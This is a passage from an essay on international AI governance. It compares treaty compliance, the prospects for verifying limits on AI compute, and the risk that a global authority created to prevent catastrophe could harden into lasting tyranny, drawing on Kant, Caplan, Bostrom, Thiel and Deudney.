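Cost explains the pattern of compliance in the table nearly as well as ceded authority does. The biological convention has no inspectors and suffered the largest known violation, while members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote one another and mostly comply. But complying with the Protocol was also in the United States' own interest. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts agreed at Montreal would cost the country $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country made them, mainly by preventing skin cancer. Because the estimated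 benefits were 65 times the cost, the United States had little need to be compelled.

The two explanations are hard to separate because states cede authority more readily when they expect compliance to be easy. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the related argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most treaties because most treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. The four agreements also differ in how easily outsiders can detect a violation and what penalty follows, which leaves four factors and too few cases to settle the influence of each.

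Comparisons within one country remove some of these differences. Iraq's secret programme came to light when inspectors gained more access. Russia destroyed some 40,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons under inspection, whereas foreign governments have never been able to confirm that it fully dismantled the Soviet biological programme. Both comparisons are imperfect, since Iraq had just lost a war and biological laboratories are harder to check than stockpiles of shells. Still, they suggest that inspection gives other states better information, although those states must also be willing to punish a determined state to stop it.

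This is discouraging for a treaty on superintelligence, which would require the leading countries to give up major benefits. Specialised AI could replace some of the medical and commercial benefits, but it might not replace a military advantage. An embargo on chips could work like the Montreal Protocol's trade limits, at least against countries that depend on imports.

### Chips and fissile material

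AI chips are easier to control than uranium in some respects. Uranium occurs naturally in many countries, while only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. Officials could count the chips as they leave the factory. The largest data centres are also hard to hide.

It is much harder to tell how a chip has been used than to detect nuclear material. Fissile material gives off radiation, and enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Inspectors could distinguish the two by measuring radiation from their warheads. In a data centre, they would find no physical trace that separates permitted computing from forbidden computing, according to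 *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and that figure doesn't shrink much from year to year, whereas the computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. A finished model is also a set of files that people can copy, so a government that bombed a data centre might still have to search for copies, which would be even harder to find than Iran's missing uranium.

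### What AI verification can do now

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been formally peer reviewed, describes six ways to check compliance, which it calls largely independent. Three rely on security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The paper considers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so a treaty that covered small clusters would need additional methods.

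The next table combines their assessment with those in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) and the two papers on arms control and a centralised AGI project.

| Method | What it could show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to data centres and chip factories | Whether chips are where their owner says | Usable now, but visits need many staff and can't monitor a site continuously |
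| Whistleblowers and interviews | Undeclared projects and false statements | Usable with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work |
| National intelligence | Hidden data centres | In use for other treaties, but difficult for third parties to check |
| Devices attached to chips | Whether the declared work matches the data traffic or power use | Needs more research, manufacturing and testing |
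| Features inside chips | What a chip has computed | Basic versions are common, but secure ones for treaties may take years |
| Examination of a model's inner workings | Whether the model would cause harm | No method that experts would generally accept as conclusive |

Researchers disagree somewhat about how well these methods would work in combination. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says governments could likely verify many agreements, even if they need to do so very soon, provided they have the political will and the monitored countries participate to some extent. Baker and colleagues think governments could eventually verify agreements with high confidence, but warn that determined states could probably evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The difference may be partly because Baker and colleagues want checks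 that work even against a state determined to cheat, while still protecting its secrets.

Methods that rely on people are therefore the main way to find hidden projects today. Suppose each of the three has a 40% chance of exposing such a project. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, and the penalty *F* must exceed about 1.3 to make restraint worthwhile. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 40% and *F* must exceed 2.5. They could plausibly fail together, because a small, loyal staff would be unlikely to report a project or reveal it in an interview.

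Even perfect verification would show only that a state had followed the rule. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors might prove a model used fewer than the permitted number of operations without proving that it was safe. The Montreal Protocol's members can measure the ozone layer itself, but no similar measurement exists for the risk from AI.

Feasibility studies also tend to set politics aside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and enforce limits, does not cover objections based on sovereignty or consumer graphics chips. A government could refuse to let a rival install a monitor on its chips even if the device worked. It would have more reason to refuse if the device could also switch the chips off, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

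Governments can work on the technology without waiting for a treaty. Many of the same methods could check whether companies obey national laws, so early work would be useful even if negotiations fail. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, more research funding, and exercises in which experts try to defeat a monitoring system before anyone relies on it. The United States and China could each start these at home.

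## Whether a global authority would be a danger itself

An international council that could switch off a country's chips could stop a dangerous project there, but it could also stop the country from resisting the council. The powers that make a global authority effective would make it dangerous in the wrong hands. Critics of world government particularly fear that it could become a tyranny that nobody can overthrow, decay slowly because it has no competitors, or leave people under officials they cannot remove. Irreversible tyranny would be by far the worst of these harms. Unremovable officials are the most likely, since some international bodies already have them.

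### Kant's soulless despotism

Immanuel Kant wanted to abolish war, but in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, first published in 1795, he argued against merging all states into one (Kant, 2010). He wrote that laws grow weaker as a government's territory expands, so a universal monarchy would be a "soulless despotism" that destroys the beginnings of good and then "collapses into anarchy". He preferred a league of independent states against war, though it could break down at any time and he admitted that it was second best. He thought that in theory states should submit to common laws as individuals do, but that they refuse to.

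In *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004), the philosopher Pauline Kleingeld discusses the potential despotism of a state of states established by coercion. On that reading, Kant's objection to a world state applies much more to a conqueror's empire than to a union that countries join freely.

Kant expected a global despotism to collapse eventually, but if it did so after states had given up their own armies and police, the dangers it was meant to contain would return and nobody would be ready for them. His reason for expecting a collapse has also weakened, because an order could take months to reach a distant province in 1795, whereas a modern government can monitor a distant province and send it orders instantly.

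### Why tyrannies have ended so far

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked how long a modern tyranny could last. Totalitarian governments try to remake the people they rule, and in the twentieth century they killed more than 100 million civilians. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, even though millions starved under them. Their systems changed when their successors were no longer willing to sacrifice as many lives to preserve them.

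Caplan thinks free neighbouring countries were probably the main reason for this change. Senior officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime can hide the comparison by closing its borders, as North Korea and communist Albania did. But it then has trouble borrowing ideas, falls behind, and may become so weak that other countries can overthrow it at little risk.

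A totalitarian world state would not face this dilemma, because its officials would have no free country to envy and it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that a few totalitarian states could achieve nearly the same stability if they divided the world among themselves, as in George Orwell's *1984*. Having several countries therefore protects against lasting totalitarianism only if at least one of them stays free.

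New technology could help totalitarian regimes last by solving the problem of succession. Caplan worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could expose sceptics inside the ruling party than about better surveillance, since totalitarian regimes were already very stable without it. Drugs that greatly extended life could keep the dictator in office.

He then estimated the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more.

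| Condition | Caplan's estimate |
|---|---|
| No condition, given what he knew in 2008 | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap, and parents control its use | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

Caplan admits that his estimates are guesses, and they do not quite fit his own text. He writes that a world government seems likely to emerge over a few centuries. If the chance of a single world state were even 50%, the 25% risk his table gives for that case would make the overall risk at least 12.5%, not 5%. He might reply that a world government could leave many countries nominally independent. His more important claim, that the risk is 250 times higher with one country than if the number of countries never falls, depends almost entirely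 on his argument about free neighbours, because no world state has existed to test it.

In the paper where he argues for stronger global governance, Bostrom similarly warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. A harmful ideology or interest group that captured it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. If any government has a 10% chance of becoming a tyranny over some long period, one world government carries a 10% risk of worldwide tyranny, while the chance that ten independent governments all become tyrannies is one in ten billion. The real advantage of separate governments is much smaller because tyrannies conquer their neighbours and inspire imitators, as they did in the 1930s.

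### Decay without competitors

A world government could do lasting harm without being cruel. The geographer Jared Diamond gives an example in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). In the fifteenth century, a political struggle at the Chinese court ended the country's ocean voyages, and because China was unified, no other ruler there could continue them. In divided Europe, several rulers and nobles turned Columbus down before Spain paid for his expedition. The example supports the idea that competition produces new ventures, but it doesn't show that those ventures will be good, since the expedition harmed the people Columbus reached.

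The worst way for an authority meant to prevent catastrophes to decay would be to lose the ability to notice them. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news because it sounds like disloyalty. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. Such governments can still act quickly on a danger they take seriously, as Stalin did in obtaining an atomic bomb. But if a global authority became a tyranny, it could end up protecting people only from the disasters its leader believed in.

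The harm a global authority could do to progress depends heavily on its scope. If it stopped only the development of superintelligence, the world would lose progress in one field, possibly for decades, while countries went on competing in medicine, energy and government.

### Officials whom nobody can remove

People who dislike their government can sometimes leave. About 2.7 million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the regime built the Berlin Wall to stop them. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* objects that nobody could "vote with their feet" against a government that ruled everywhere. It adds that a world government would worsen voter ignorance, which already weakens national democracy.

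Even a limited international body can be hard to hold to account. In 2010 UN peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti, where it killed nearly 10,000 people. Victims sued in the United States, but an appeals court upheld the UN's immunity in 2016. The secretary-general apologised later that year. Haitian voters could not dismiss anyone responsible, and their government had little power over the UN, which it depended on.

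This is a serious injustice, but it is not lock-in, because member states can replace the UN's leaders, change its rules or stop paying for it. Unremovable officials become a permanent danger only if governments lose those powers too.

### Thiel's case against a one-world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, has brought the fear of world government to a wider audience. At Oxford in 2023, he suggested that people should perhaps fear "the one-world totalitarian state more than Armageddon", according to *What's Up With Peter Thiel's Obsession With the Antichrist?* in The New Republic. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a post on Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale's blog, quotes Thiel calling one-world governance the "default political solution" to existential risks.

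Thiel expresses this in religious terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the essay he published with Sam Wolfe in July 2026 portrays the Antichrist as a well-meaning administrator who uses the language of safety and global coordination to justify sweeping authority. In a series of closed lectures on the subject, described in Causeur's *L'Antéchrist, c'est les autres*, he presents nation-states as the force that holds back a world state.

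Thiel's practical claim, which doesn't depend on his theology, is that frightened people will accept powers they would otherwise refuse. There is some historical support for this. After the Reichstag fire in February 1933, the German government suspended civil liberties, supposedly to protect the country from communist violence, and the decree stayed in force until 1945. But governments also use emergency powers against real emergencies. The argument is a reason to examine what powers a proposal would create and how they would end, but it can't show that a particular danger is exaggerated.

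Critics of Peter Thiel focus on his interests. Fortune remarks that the Antichrist he describes resembles "everyone who wants to regulate Peter Thiel", and Causeur says that Palantir's mass-surveillance tools could serve the kind of state he fears. His motives do not make him wrong, but Causeur's point matters because a national government could use the same tools to entrench itself.

In lectures quoted by The UnPopulist's *Peter Thiel Looks Everywhere for the Antichrist Except the Mirror*, Thiel calls America the natural candidate both to restrain the one-world state and to become it. A country powerful enough to prevent a world government may also be powerful enough to impose one, so keeping authority with states is an incomplete defence if one state could come to dominate the rest.

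### Deudney's union without a large state

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that anarchy and despotism are both dangerous because nothing restrains the people who control the weapons. He proposes a union in which members restrain one another and the central institutions stay small, as an alternative to both independent states and a powerful world government.

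His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states gave up the right to make war on one another but kept their own militias. Congress, the president and the courts checked each other. In 1860 the regular federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers in a country of 31 million people.

Deudney also argues that the present nuclear order already contains an element of despotism. A single leader may have minutes to decide whether to launch weapons that could kill millions, with no time for a legislature to object. A union that put those weapons under shared control would reduce that leader's power over everyone else. This is a good argument against assuming that international authority always increases unchecked power.

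The American example also shows what could go wrong. Weak central government left slaveholders free to tyrannise about four million people. Eleven states then tried to secede, and more than 600,000 soldiers died in the war that followed. The federal government came out of the war much stronger. A world union might protect local tyrants while it stayed weak, or grow powerful while trying to hold itself together.

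### Would an unrestrained race concentrate more power?

Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty would create "some pathways for authoritarian risk", but they think the current trajectory is riskier. They warn that governments could use advanced AI for mass surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression. They do not estimate either risk.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes how competition between governments might lead to rule by an AI oligarchy. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), governments under pressure from rivals give AI companies special legal treatment, and the companies absorb much of the economy and become partners of security agencies. A few organisations could then cut whole countries off from technology their economies depend on. Rulers would also need fewer workers and soldiers, so ordinary people would lose much of their power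 to resist. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast, and says that such rule might not be much better than an AI catastrophe.

Whether a race would end in one country's domination depends largely on how long the winner could keep its lead. In a footnote, Caplan doubts that anyone could monopolise a breakthrough long enough to subjugate the world, because modern communications spread knowledge quickly. Scher and colleagues themselves estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. That estimate supports Caplan if progress stays gradual, but it is much less reassuring if AI systems begin to design their successors so quickly that six months is enough to build a superintelligence.

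An authority created by a treaty on one technology would also lack most features of a totalitarian state. Caplan quotes a standard list of these features: an all-embracing ideology, a single ruling party, police terror, control of communications and armed forces, and command of the economy. An agency that inspects chips would start with none of them, but it would have more influence over the economy than a nuclear inspectorate because so many industries use AI.

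The danger depends partly on the type of institution. A joint laboratory could eventually give a superintelligence to whoever controlled the laboratory, whereas a ban leaves none for anyone to seize. The MIRI draft is safer in that respect, although its Executive Council would give two governments great influence over everyone else. If those two became tyrannies and protected each other, the result would be close to the world of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

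### Safeguards and what they cost

A narrow mandate is the simplest safeguard. Caplan quotes the journalist Robert Wright, who asked whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers, which inspectors might search for anthrax, or over their lives. Caplan calls this best-case thinking. He expects an environmental agency with real power, for example, to end up running much of its members' domestic policy, and perhaps to grow into a political union. The European Economic Community did expand in this way. But the IAEA has existed since 1957 without acquiring an army or the power to tax, so expansion is not inevitable. Requiring every member's consent before an agency takes on new subjects would help contain it, but might leave it unable to respond to a danger its founders overlooked.

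Dividing power can limit abuse without relying on good rulers. Kant thought that even a race of intelligent devils could live under law if their constitution set their selfish aims against one another. In a global authority, one body might write the rules, a second inspect, and a third approve penalties. Emergency measures might require the agreement of three independent bodies. If each body would approve 90% of justified measures and 20% of abusive ones, all three would agree to 73% of the justified measures and 0.8% of the abusive ones. More than a quarter of the justified measures would therefore fail. The protection would disappear if one faction captured all three bodies.

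Courts are a better check on a global authority when the authority does not control them. In 2001 the Security Council listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a suspected supporter of terrorism. Governments had to freeze his assets without a hearing. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU measure that applied the listing to him, partly because it violated his right to defend himself. The Council created an ombudsperson for such cases in 2009 and removed Kadi from the list in 2012. The European court could not overrule the Council, but it could stop the EU from carrying out the order. A world court with judges chosen by the authority it supervised would be a much weaker check.

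Expiry dates force governments to reconsider. The Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. The treaty that created the European Coal and Steel Community expired after 50 years, in 2002, but the wider European Community took over its work. An expiry date therefore does not guarantee that a power will end. It also risks ending protection too soon. An authority that needed renewal every ten years, with a 90% chance of success each time, would have only a 66% chance of lasting 50 years.

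A right to leave is the best protection against abuse because a country can use it without the authority's agreement. But a country that wants to build a forbidden weapon can use it too, so an authority that is easy to leave can do little about a determined cheat. If leaving is nearly impossible, in law or in practice, a country that joined a limited inspection system may be trapped when that system turns into something much worse.

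One compromise would let members leave only as a group. Suppose an authority has 20 leading members, each with a 5% chance of wanting to leave for bad reasons in a given year. If any member can leave alone, the chance that at least one wants to is 64%. If at least five must leave together, the chance that enough want to is only 0.3%. If the authority became so oppressive that each member had a 50% chance of wanting to leave, the chance that at least five would want to would be 99.4%.

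The calculation assumes that members decide independently and can safely say what they want. Both assumptions might be false under a tyranny. Allies could also arrange to leave together, and four mistreated countries would have no way out. Still, the example shows that there are options between letting members leave freely and never letting them leave.

### Weighing catastrophe against lock-in

A country deciding whether to support a global authority has to compare two risks. Let *C* be the number of percentage points by which the authority reduces the chance of catastrophe, *L* the number by which it raises the chance of lock-in, and *k* how bad lock-in is relative to the catastrophe. The authority is worth having, leaving aside its ordinary costs and benefits, if

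*C* > *L* × *k*.

The numbers below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Case | *C* | *L* | *k* | *L* × *k* | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in is as bad as the catastrophe | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| Lock-in is one and a half times as bad | 6 | 5 | 1.5 | 7.5 | No |
| Safeguards halve the added lock-in risk but cost one point of protection | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 | Yes |
| The authority also prevents two points of lock-in risk from a race | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | Yes |
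| Humanity could recover from the catastrophe but not from lock-in | 6 | 5 | 10 | 50 | No |

In the first two cases, the answer changes when *k* passes 1.2. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about the authority. The last case matters because writers use "catastrophe" for very different events. A disaster at Bostrom's threshold, such as the death of 15% of humanity, would leave most people alive to rebuild. A government might reasonably accept some risk of permanent tyranny to prevent extinction but refuse the same risk to prevent such a disaster.

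On Caplan's figures, a full world government looks like a close call even under fairly favourable assumptions. He puts the lock-in risk over the next 1,000 years at 25% in a world with one country, which is 24.9 points higher than in a world where the number of countries never falls. If an equally bad catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, its chance over the same period is 63%. A world government that halved the yearly risk would lower that by 24 points, to 39%. Caplan's 25% doesn't carry over to an inspection agency, because he gave it for a world in which all other countries have disappeared.

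Nobody can estimate most of these inputs well:

- *C* depends on the original danger and on how much of it the authority would remove. The nuclear record gives a rough guide to one danger, but experts disagree enormously about superintelligence, and nobody has tested a global ban on it.
- *L* has no direct record at all. Historians can study how national tyrannies began and ended, but their free neighbours may have been what ended them. *L* must also be a net figure, because a race could end in tyranny too.
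- *k* is partly a moral judgement. Most Cambodians survived the Khmer Rouge, and a tyranny that falls after 50 years is clearly better than extinction. Caplan nevertheless wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse. The answer depends on how long the tyranny lasts and whether life under it is worth living.

Given this difficulty, Robin Hanson would prioritize improving institutions, he writes in his Overcoming Bias reply to Bostrom, so that people can gain more of the benefits of governance with fewer of its dangers. Governments can test some safeguards, such as outside courts, separate inspectorates and expiry dates, in agencies with limited powers. They would learn little about how those safeguards would withstand a determined attempt to seize a world government, but could discover which ones fail even under ordinary pressure.
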